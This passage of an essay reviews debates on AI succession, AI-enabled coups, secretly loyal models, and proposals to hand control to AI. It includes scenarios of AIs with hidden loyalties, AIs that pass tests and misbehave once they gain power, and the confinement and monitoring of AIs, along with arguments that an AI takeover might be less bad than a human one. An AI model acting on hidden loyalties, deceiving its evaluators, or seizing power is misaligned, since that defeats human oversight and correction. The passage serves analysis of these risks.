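If humans would never hand over control, however good the successor, keeping control would be worth only 50. Barnett agrees that the option to hand over later has value only if humanity would use it well. He adds that waiting is not neutral, because the people alive today will die and other humans, with values of their own, will replace them.

### If AI successors feel nothing

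Shiller accepts that we can reasonably doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious. If we replaced ourselves with AIs and had guessed wrong, there might be nobody left who could experience anything. Replacing humans might still have the higher expected value. If AIs had a 70% chance of being conscious and would live twice as well as humans in that case, their expected value would be 1.4 times that of humans. But there would also be a 30% chance that all experience disappeared for good. Waiting to learn more about consciousness would lose us very little by comparison, since the reachable universe shrinks so slowly.

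Beings without feelings might still matter morally. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen asks whether a being can have moral standing without a life that can go better or worse for it. We owe other people respect as well as help, and an AI with aims of its own might deserve respect even if nothing could benefit it. But a duty to respect existing AIs would not give us a reason to create billions more, let alone to let them replace beings who can feel.

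### Consent and attachment to humanity

Torres argues that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want digital beings to take over. Most have never had to consider the question, but anyone who wants to replace humanity without their agreement needs a justification that Shiller doesn't offer. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AIs, asks any AI that is considering replacing humanity to discuss it at length with a reasonably representative group of people first.

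A successionist might reply that parents don't ask everyone's permission before having children, even though those children will eventually replace the present generation. But one couple's children don't prevent their neighbours from having children. If just 1% of people chose to keep having children, there would still be about 83 million humans, roughly the population of Germany. A process that respected everyone's choice would therefore probably lead to humans and AIs living side by side rather than to AIs replacing humans.

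Shiller and Barnett both suspect that the wish to preserve humanity is a prejudice in favour of our species. Barnett tests this by imagining a policy that would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At the present death rate, about 6 billion people would die during the delay, many of them from ageing. Reducing the risk by one point would save about 83 million of today's population on average. Barnett thinks that if AIs would build a civilisation in our place anyway, only someone who valued the human species for its own sake would accept the delay. He sees the main harm of extinction by AI as the deaths of everyone alive, and doesn't think that would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

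People can reject that trade and still care about humanity's survival. Parents favour their own children without believing that other children matter less. Prejudice is wrong largely because it harms those it excludes, and an AI that nobody creates suffers no harm. Attachment to humanity could therefore justify not creating successors, but not cruelty to AIs that already exist. This attachment also casts doubt on Shiller's premise that we would lose little by being replaced, since people who want grandchildren, or want their language or religion to survive, would lose a great deal. Replacement by a flourishing AI civilisation need not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but it could still be a serious loss for them.

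### Whether human hearts deserve more trust

Those who prefer a human future usually assume that humans have roughly the right values. Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) examines that assumption. He begins with Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other" and want too much control over the future, even though our human descendants may also have values very different from ours. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real problem.

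The problem is worse if value is fragile. Two sets of values can agree in everyday life but diverge completely when someone with enormous power pursues them as far as possible. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through several stations before ending on opposite sides of the map. The argument applies to humans as well as AIs. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants only to prevent suffering would both give to charity today. With control of the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second would leave it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a perfect life in a simulation, but Yudkowsky thinks such a life would lack most of what matters.

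Humans might come to agree on values after enough reflection, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient empirical claim that still needs a defence, because if there are no moral truths to discover, nothing corrects a person's values the way failed predictions correct their beliefs about the world. People's selfish desires might also be satisfied with limited resources, leaving the rest for more generous purposes. If so, could developers give AIs similarly limited desires?

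Taken to its extreme, this distrust would lead a person to trust only their present self, because even reading a book or falling in love might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip maker. But he doubts that we should judge people or AIs mainly by what they would do with absolute power. Societies already contain people with conflicting values, and they use elections, courts and rival institutions so that the outcome doesn't depend on what any one person would do with that much power.

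Human preferences can also be a bad target for alignment. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025) reports the economist Scott Sumner's stronger claim that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. In his example, an unaligned AI built by Nazis would have more empathy for Jews than one that shared its makers' values. The example shows that alignment with bad people is dangerous, but an unaligned AI might care about nobody and kill both groups.

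Dividing power among many AIs would not be enough either. One AI might want staples and another thumbtacks, and they might trade peacefully while leaving nothing for people. Carlsmith concludes that those who care about good outcomes need enough power to protect themselves, though they do not need to rule everyone else.

One reader replies that sharing the world with powerful beings who have other values need not make us worse off. The average person among 8 billion has a tenth of the relative power they would have among 800 million, yet most of us are probably better off in the larger world. The reader accepts that this might not hold if the new beings were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

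### The case for restraint and pluralism

Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (named after a hypothetical paperclip-making AI) distinguishes two fears about AIs whose values differ from ours. They might kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments, or they might gain control peacefully and use it for things we find worthless. He illustrates the peaceful case with a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey every law and fill their garages with paperclips, and a liberal society tolerates this as it does stamp collecting.

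Suppose these people work harder and coordinate better than everyone else, and within a few decades have more power than all other groups combined. They still respect everyone's rights, and their neighbours live in comfort, but they turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste. He also thinks it is very different from mass murder, because distant galaxies don't belong to us, so losing them is more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded.

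On this view, we may use force to defend people from attack and compete peacefully for unclaimed resources, but we may not attack peaceful neighbours on the grounds that we would make better use of what they own. Carlsmith notes that neither a strict utilitarian with enough power nor Bostrom's pleasure-maximising AI would recognise this limit.

Carlsmith extends the same tolerance to AIs that share the world with us. If they are cooperative and matter morally, their different values are not enough reason to deny them any influence. Excluding them on that basis would also mean excluding many humans, and eventually everyone except the person deciding. Tolerance would not cover AIs that wanted to murder people, or anyone who wanted to torture or enslave others. Carlsmith is open to including AIs without consciousness, partly because aliens with a different kind of mind might dismiss us on similar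 grounds.

Restraint would therefore rule out both forcing humans to make way for AIs and enslaving AIs to benefit humans. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that it would be extremely difficult to develop AI without either endangering humanity or mistreating AIs that deserve moral concern. Even giving an AI good values might wrong it. The writer C. S. Lewis argued that people who don't believe in objective morality become tyrants when they try to shape the values of future generations. Carlsmith mostly disagrees, because creating Bob instead of Alice is different from brainwashing Alice until she resembles Bob. But retraining an AI that already has its own values may be closer to brainwashing.

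These principles leave many questions open, including who should own the unclaimed galaxies and whether a society may tax rich paperclip lovers to help everyone else. Carlsmith accepts that the principles can't guarantee a good future and that people need power to enforce them. If AI made one group of humans or machines much stronger than all the others, everyone else would depend on that group to restrain itself.

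## Whether rule by a few humans would be better than rule by AI

A few people could rule by commanding AI systems that obeyed every order. A plan that prevents an AI takeover may still leave someone in charge of such systems, so its value depends partly on whether a human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

AI could free a ruler from depending on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government and failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a dictator's supporters can also overthrow him if they become dissatisfied. An army of obedient drones and robots would not refuse his orders or overthrow him.

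An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group who use AI in place of human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three things that would make one more likely:

1. AI systems are loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist that the AI in the army and civil service obey him personally, even when his orders break the law.
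2. AI systems have hidden loyalties. An AI might appear to serve the public while secretly working for someone who had tampered with its training. If it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
3. A few people have exclusive access to the strongest AI. They could use it to plan strategy, design weapons or influence the public while everyone else relied on much weaker systems.

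A president is better placed to demand open loyalty from military AI, while a company insider is better placed to plant a hidden loyalty. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson suggests that the danger of such coups may be comparable in importance to that of misalignment.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments agree on rules forbidding AI systems from helping with a coup, and that military AI put the law above the orders of any individual. Armed forces could buy AI from several developers so that no one person controlled all of it. Independent auditors could search models for hidden loyalties, and strong security could stop insiders from planting them. To prevent exclusive access to the strongest abilities, companies could share them with several independent groups and disclose what their best systems can do and how they use their computing power.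 Governments would avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless other dangers made it necessary.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages against hidden loyalties, though they still have work to do. Timing matters for all these measures, because people may agree to share power while nobody knows who will end up ahead, but a clear leader would have much less reason to.

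### A company head who never needs a coup

In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario by Alex Kastner set in 2027, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He wants a wonderful future for humanity, but he also likes being in control. With the help of an AI model that only he can use without supervision, he makes the company's next models secretly loyal to him.

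The government soon puts a committee in charge of OpenBrain and takes away the company head's special access, but the committee relies on an AI that already works for him. To stay ahead of China, the government then gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. The AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces, promotes the company head on social media and quietly undermines his opponents. He could stage a coup but never needs to. The president becomes a figurehead, and foreign diplomats negotiate with the company head first. He leads America's expansion into space under the rule that whoever arrives first owns what they find.

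In this version, most people live in peace and prosperity. Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could also become a police state or commit genocide. He thinks even a mild one would probably make humanity less likely to use the cosmic endowment well.

Members of the project put the chance that a company head becomes dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takeover happens. For someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20%, that means an overall chance of 1.6% to 16%. Including small groups of plotters would raise that range.

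The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension. The scenario also depends on one company having a large lead and being run by someone willing to seize power. Kastner thinks that if alignment proved so hard that governments had to coordinate a slowdown, officials would probably watch the companies closely enough to make such a plot less likely.

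A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the scenario doubts that subtle manipulation could achieve so much. He guesses, with low confidence, that it would multiply the company head's chances by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had already raised this worry in an email that a lawsuit later made public. He argued against giving the organisation a structure that would let one of its leaders become a dictator.

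### How wealth could turn into political control

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting it. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Hadshar suggests that elections might continue but stop mattering. Checks on power developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed, so a small elite with a vast AI workforce might bypass them.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this could happen as a tail risk (an unlikely but catastrophic outcome). In his scenario, governments that want faster growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then help finance and protect them. With cheaper capital than their competitors, the companies buy power stations, chip makers and the businesses that use their AI.

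Their customers become trapped as well, because a firm that has replaced its staff with AI can't easily go back. Its supplier can then raise prices until it takes most of the firm's profit. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the world economy. The supplier's owners could then punish a firm or a whole country by withdrawing the AI it depends on, much as workers withdraw their labour in a general strike.

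At a more advanced stage, the rich might not need customers either. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays taxes and spends the profit on food, clothes and servants. With advanced AI, it could make robots instead and have them grow its food, sew its clothes and clean its house. It would pay no wages and sell nothing, which would leave the state little to tax. Even a feudal lord depended on his steward, blacksmith and peasants. Carvalho doubts that an elite that no longer needed other people would pay for a universal basic income, and in his worst case it lets most people die or kills them.

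Ordinary people might also become less able to resist. If an AI programmer improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85%, fewer students will learn programming. The same AI might then beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Surveillance could also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced unrest.

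The black hole depends on AI remaining expensive to develop. Carvalho thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If anyone could run powerful AI themselves, no supplier could threaten to cut them off. But companies that built popular services on top of it might still dominate, as Google and Amazon did on the internet, and employers would still need fewer workers. Carvalho's darkest outcome also requires elites to care about almost nothing except their material interests. Rich people are also motivated by loyalty, status and rivalry, and some might side with the public.

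Countries could pull apart as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how a small lead could grow if AI made economic growth keep accelerating. Suppose the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), and one country is a single unit of time ahead of another on the same path. The ratio between their economies is

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large when t is 1 and about 150 times as large when t is 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never change.

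Companies and states are already fighting over who controls AI. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company that can limit what an army does with AI might restrain a would-be dictator,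 but that ability would also give the company's leaders power over the army.

### Davidson's comparison of human and AI rulers

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls his note rough. He starts by observing that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness, and people still gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers, by contrast, can monitor an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour.

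One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is that people also talk more nicely than they act. Today's models have nothing to gain or lose in most tests of their generosity, and they might behave more like us if they had something at stake.

We also need to compare the people and AIs that would actually seize power, not average ones. Suppose we score values on a scale where the average human gets 0 and about two thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. We expect a future AI to score 1, but we are twice as uncertain about it, so there is about a two-thirds chance that it falls between −1 and 3. If both follow a bell curve and only those below −1 seize power, 16% of each would do so. The average score among those who seize power would be

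humans: 0 − 1 × 1.53 = −1.53

AIs: 1 − 2 × 1.53 = −2.05

The AIs are better than the humans on average, but the AIs that take over are worse than the humans who do, because AI values are uncertain enough to include much worse extremes.

Davidson uses a similar picture but doesn't think it is quite right. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect laws and accept correction. An AI might want a wonderful future for everyone but still take over because its training failed to make it defer to people. If seizing power were unrelated to the values on our scale, the average AI ruler would score 1 and the average human ruler 0.

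That seems too generous to the humans. Davidson expects people who seize absolute power to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some might also torture their enemies out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with alien goals would have no reason to do. But many dictators are cruel because they fear losing power, so a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth might become kinder.

Such a ruler could also reflect on his values. He would probably start out valuing friendship, love and play as most people do, and might come to regret how he had gained power. But he would choose his own advisers, and AI systems he had designed to please him might tell him he was right. Davidson thinks a superintelligent ruler would be less likely than a human to make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, although a human who took good advice from AI could avoid them too.

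Whether AI rule would be better depends largely on how developers train future AI. Davidson worries that they will rely more on automated tasks, which reward an AI for finishing on time and using resources efficiently rather than for being kind. An AI with mainly those drives might waste most of the future. He still expects it to care about things that people can recognise as good. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replies that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another reader thinks Davidson is right only if alignment is easy.

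The same critic thinks an AI ruler would be much more likely than a human dictator to cause human extinction, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out and a dictator who wants to be loved or feared needs people. Someone else answers that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, so an unconstrained dictator might replace nearly everybody. Even then, any survivors might eventually improve their society, which would be impossible after extinction.

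A human ruler is also certain to be conscious, as are any people he keeps alive, but an AI ruler and any minds it created might feel nothing. AI systems' statements about their own feelings are poor evidence of whether they have any, because companies have reasons to make some systems seem to have feelings and to train others to deny having them, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out.

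### Assumptions that change the verdict

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the future of a plural society, in which many people and institutions share power, is worth 100 on average. All the numbers here are illustrations, not estimates.

A human autocrat might have a 30% chance of reflecting and ruling well (worth 80), a 60% chance of using the future mainly for himself (15), and a 10% chance of being cruel on a vast scale (−30). The expected value is

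0.3 × 80 + 0.6 × 15 + 0.1 × (−30) = 30

A misaligned AI might have a 10% chance of keeping most human values (70), a 20% chance of leaving people a small but comfortable place (15), and a 70% chance of producing nothing of value (0). Its expected value is

0.1 × 70 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.7 × 0 = 10

The human is better on these assumptions, but several changes would reverse the order.

| Change | Human autocrat | Misaligned AI |
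|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 |
| Only 5% of autocrats rule well and 20% are cruel | 9 | 10 |
| Vast cruelty is worth −300 | 3 | 10 |
| The AI has a 40% chance of keeping most human values, and a 40% chance of producing nothing | 30 | 31 |
| The futures that seemed worthless contain AIs whose lives are worth 40 | 30 | 38 |

The last change depends on whether AIs have experiences. The chance that they do would have to be above about 71% for rule by the AI to be better. Someone who thinks only the AI's effects on humans matter would ignore this row.

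Neither ruler comes close to 100 in any row, so we can prefer a plural society without deciding which ruler is worse. That would change if we expected divided power to end in a devastating war, or in the kind of competition Assadi describes, where nobody gets the future they want. A plural society worth less than 30 would be worse than the autocrat in the original example.

### When preventing one takeover makes another more likely

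The comparison has practical consequences when a policy reduces one risk and increases the other. Suppose there is now a 20% chance of an AI takeover, a 10% chance of a human takeover and a 70% chance that society stays plural. With the original values, the future is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.7 × 100 = 75

A government might merge all its AI companies into one closely guarded project, so that they no longer had to race each other. Suppose this reduced the chance of an AI takeover to 12% but raised the chance of a human takeover to 22%, because whoever ran the project would have exclusive access to the best AI. The future would then be worth

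0.12 × 10 + 0.22 × 30 + 0.66 × 100 = 73.8

The programme would make an AI takeover much less likely and still do more harm than good. In general, if a policy lowers the chance of an AI takeover by a and raises the chance of a human takeover by b, the change in value is

90a − 70b

The policy does harm if b is more than about 1.3 times a.

If the project only turned AI takeovers into human ones, raising the risk of human takeover by the same 8 percentage points, it would gain 1.6. But if vast cruelty were worth −300, as in the table, the autocrat would be worth 3 and the project would lose about 0.6. Whether to go ahead with a project like this therefore depends entirely on which ruler is worse.

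Alignment research raises a similar question, because AI that reliably obeys people could also obey a dictator. One reader in the LessWrong discussion suggests comparing worlds where alignment barely succeeds with worlds where it barely fails, because those are the ones extra research could affect. An AI that was almost aligned would probably keep more human values than a typical misaligned AI, so preventing its takeover might gain less than we expect.

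A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who attempted a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power, because they would have to trust the AI with great power and could not easily ask other humans to help control it. If a third of the extra human takeovers in our example ended with the AI in charge, the merged project would lose 2 points instead of 1.2. Kastner notes that an AI loyal to a plotter and one that planned to betray him would look the same from outside, which might deter some people from attempting a coup.

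Spreading AI widely has the opposite problem. If it cut the risk of a human takeover from 10% to 4% but raised the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 25%, the future would be worth 74.7, again slightly less than before.

Some safeguards could reduce both risks. An audit for hidden loyalty to a person might also reveal an AI's own hidden goals, and monitoring that no individual can switch off would make it harder for an insider or a rogue AI to act unnoticed. In our example, reducing each risk by two percentage points would gain 3.2. Kastner thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

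## Handing control to AI by choice

Some people hope to avoid both kinds of takeover by giving power to an AI they have good reason to trust. In a handover, or handoff, humans choose to give AI the final say over the direction of society. This differs from a takeover or a coup because nobody seizes power. It also requires a decision, whereas people can lose influence gradually without anyone deciding that they should.

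The idea became known as "handoverism" in 2026. In *Against Against Handover*, published that October, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes it from successionism. As Parekh (2026) summarises the distinction in *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, successionists want AI to rule even at humanity's expense, while handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander thinks this is plausible. According to Parekh, Teslo roughly estimates from conversations that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the big labs holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them.

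### Handing over tasks, trust and the final say

People can give an AI a task without handing over control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that his AI coding tool is making decisions as he writes, but he can read or reject its code, or switch to another tool. Castro reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between an AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish and an AI that governs society.

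Many small delegations can make it unclear who has the final say. A finance ministry might let AI forecast revenue, draft the budget and check the draft for mistakes. The minister would still sign the budget, but might no longer know enough to refuse. People's ability to recognize and stop bad decisions is therefore a better test of whether they have the final say than their formal authority.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust, which means relying on AI systems that could do great harm by betraying the people who rely on them, from handing over decisions, which means letting the AI choose what to do. A general whose air defences run on AI that obeys every order has handed over trust but still makes most of the decisions. If a town lets an AI set its speed limits but can overrule it at any council meeting, it has handed over those decisions without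 having to trust the AI much. Kokotajlo notes that someone could be confident that an AI would never lie or disobey and still not want it in charge of everything.

AI safety researchers often have a narrower handover in mind. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* defines deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other dangers and making strategic decisions. The reason for deferring is that restrictions will not be enough to control AI systems once they are sufficiently capable. One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* thinks it may be right to hand over trust even when there is a serious chance the AIs are plotting against us, because the alternatives could be worse. Handover is then an emergency measure, whereas others, including Alexander, think it could be good in itself.

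### Alexander's five arrangements

Alexander treats the state as a service provider. On this view, a government should be judged by how well it serves people, so if an AI served them better than politicians do, there would be a strong case for letting it govern. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) describes similar reasoning among people in the industry. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to let AI prevent disasters would be as irrational as continuing to drive as much as before.

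The comparison with a service also suggests a limit on how much control people can safely hand over. We can change our electricity supplier if the service gets worse, and the threat of leaving helps keep it good. A provider that controlled the army and could not be dismissed would serve people well only as long as it wanted to.

Alexander's five arrangements give AI different amounts of power. "Kemalist AI" alludes to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed several elected governments. "President Claude" puts an AI such as Anthropic's Claude in the highest office, and "Parliament of Angels" suggests a legislature of AIs. In political philosophy, a "Night Watchman" is a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The fifth arrangement is "God", and Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that once he was satisfied a godlike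 AI was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

How much people could take back depends on what else the AI controls. The table takes each arrangement in its plainest form.

| Arrangement | What the AI decides | What people could still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether anyone has broken the constitution | Ordinary laws and governments, but the constitution only if the AI accepted the change |
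| President Claude | How to run the government | The AI's decisions, and its appointment, if courts and soldiers would enforce a vote against it |
| Parliament of Angels | What the law is | Laws, if voters could replace the AIs or overrule them by referendum |
| Night Watchman | When to use force | Anything they could change peacefully, but not the watchman |
| God | Everything | Only what the AI chose to let them reverse |

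How much governing an AI does is a poor guide to how permanent its power is. An AI president might make thousands of decisions a day and still leave office after losing an election. Nobody could remove a night watchman that held all the weapons, even if it hardly ever intervened. Even the constitutional guardian could become a ruler, because someone has to decide what the constitution means, and the guardian might do so itself, as Turkey's generals did.

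The case for giving an AI full discretion also includes a philosophical response to the fear that a wise AI would discover values we find alien. An essay from Forethought argues that if some things are objectively valuable, then on standard views we should want them, even if they conflict with our present wishes. If nothing is objectively valuable, the essay argues, a reflective AI would have no alien truths to find and would produce an improved version of human values.

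The second half of this argument assumes that the AI would start from human values rather than its own, and that there is one improved version of those values. Carlsmith warns that two people could reason carefully and still want very different futures. The AI would then have to choose between them or arrange a compromise. Either would be a political decision that people might want to make themselves.

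### How *AI 2040* would stage a transfer

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives the most concrete account of a handover, in Teslo's view. It tells the story of a plan that goes fairly well. The co-authors stress that they are recommending this future, not predicting it, and in AI Futures Project's launch post they call it the least bad plan they know of. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It has five stages:

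1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s they set a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Anyone in the world can use the resulting systems.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the most brilliant humans, and set billions of copies to work on aligning AI and on other problems.
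4. Around 2040, if they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes final control of nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so presidents and party leaders still make everyday decisions.
5. Only then do the AIs develop superintelligence. In the story they start almost at once, but Alexander says that if they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them wait.

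During the third stage, safety would depend on confining the AIs, because nobody would yet know whether they were trustworthy. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors. If an AI escaped, people would be ready to bargain with it. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

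He gives several reasons for not staying at this stage indefinitely, the first being that agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years in his account. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed could also eventually produce a dangerous military AI, though the project estimates that this would take more than a decade. Finally, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to build, until nobody could monitor everyone able to build it.

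Most of these dangers come from people, so the plan gives AI the final say over the weapons. If a president tried to launch nuclear missiles during a coup, the AI in charge of them would refuse.

Until 2040, people could reverse almost everything by lowering the ceiling or shutting down the data centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes keeping the decade reversible as one of the plan's aims. After 2040, people could still change policies, but they could take back the sovereignty layer only if the AIs agreed. The AIs would also decide what counts as policy and what counts as sovereignty. If a president declared an emergency, postponed an election and ordered troops into the capital, whoever guards against coups would have to decide whether this was one, and that decision might matter more than years of ordinary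 policy.

In the story, people also have little leverage by the time they have to decide. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Everyone's share of the new wealth rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, but most people can no longer strike, and both they and their governments depend on income the AIs produce. This might make it hard for people to refuse the handover in 2040 or to insist on conditions.

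Even if the plan's assumptions hold, it is hard to choose when to hand over control. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary, describes a threshold called Min-H, the least capable AI worth handing over to. Such an AI must at least be able to automate AI research and technical safety work. A much more capable AI could deceive people more easily, but the summary's writer finds the explanation for stopping at Min-H "pretty fuzzy". In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers says that people should mostly be handing decisions to the AIs by the end of the story, which requires AIs that are good at philosophy. The writer concedes that such AIs may be very hard to build and may not emerge by default.

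### Whether anyone could know that an AI was benevolent

Alexander's proposals all begin once people are satisfied that the AI is aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever establish that. People can test how an AI behaves when it has limited power, but nobody can safely let it practise with the kind of power a handover would give it.

Suppose 100 AIs might take charge. Eighty are benevolent, ten sometimes misbehave in tests, and ten recognise tests and behave perfectly until they have power. Thorough testing would eliminate the ten that misbehave in tests, so an AI chosen at random from the remaining 90 would have about an 89% chance of being benevolent. More tests of the same kind would not improve that chance, however many were run.

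Other evidence that an AI can be trusted might come from examining how it reaches its decisions or how its training shaped its goals. Alexander hopes that the AIs of the 2030s will design a new, more mathematical kind of AI, with a proof that it is aligned or at least "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction. Such a proof would show only that the system met a written specification, and people would still have to know that the specification captured what they wanted. A proof of corrigibility alone would be a reason to trust the AI only while somebody could correct it, and after a full handover nobody could.

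Supporters of handover can reply that keeping humans in charge is also risky. Suppose that human control carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, such as from nuclear war, and that the AI has an 11% chance of being bad, which each year of research cuts by a tenth. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk from AI by 1.1 percentage points and adds 0.2 points of risk from human control, so it is clearly worthwhile. After about 16 years, the chance of a bad AI has fallen to 2%, and another year of research would remove only as much risk as it added. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should then hand over control, despite the remaining 2% risk of disaster.

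This reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but it depends on two numbers that nobody knows. If further research can't reduce the 11% risk, waiting gains nothing on this calculation, but handing over control would still mean accepting an 11% chance of permanent disaster. The calculation also assumes that human control will always be as dangerous as it is now. Aligned AIs could reduce that danger without having the final say. The AIs best suited to take control would also be the most useful advisers, and could, for example, monitor treaties or warn of an attack.

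### Consent and self-government

Even a benevolent AI would need some right to rule. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or how most of humanity could be said to have agreed to one. In *AI 2040*, for example, two governments negotiate the central agreement. The remaining countries, where about four fifths of the world's people live, receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers that don't really vote.

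A worldwide vote would answer part of this objection, but it would not settle whether voters may bind people who are not yet born. Each generation inherits laws it never chose, but it can usually repeal them. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. An irreversible handover by majority vote would raise the same problem for a whole civilisation.

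Some people also value self-government apart from its results. An adult with an excellent guardian might be healthier and richer than one who managed alone, but could still reasonably resent having a guardian. In his reply to Axios, Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and said that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Teslo worries about what people would do all day as well as who would rule them. Supporters of handover tend to take the end of human labour for granted, and Teslo has found few satisfying accounts of how people would remain useful to one another.

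People can delegate important decisions without losing much self-government. Judges and central bankers already make such decisions, which voters can't directly overturn, and few people feel enslaved by them. But legislatures created these offices, and legislatures or constitutional amendments can abolish them. Handing monetary policy to an AI would reduce self-government only slightly if the arrangement could be ended in the same way. The loss becomes serious when nobody can end the arrangement, or when the AI controls so much that people have nothing important left to decide.

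Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies AI's long-term effects on society, thinks the industry has largely stopped arguing about handing control to AI. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in AI accept that machines will take over the running of companies and governments because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz, has met the same resignation among some developers in San Francisco, who want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

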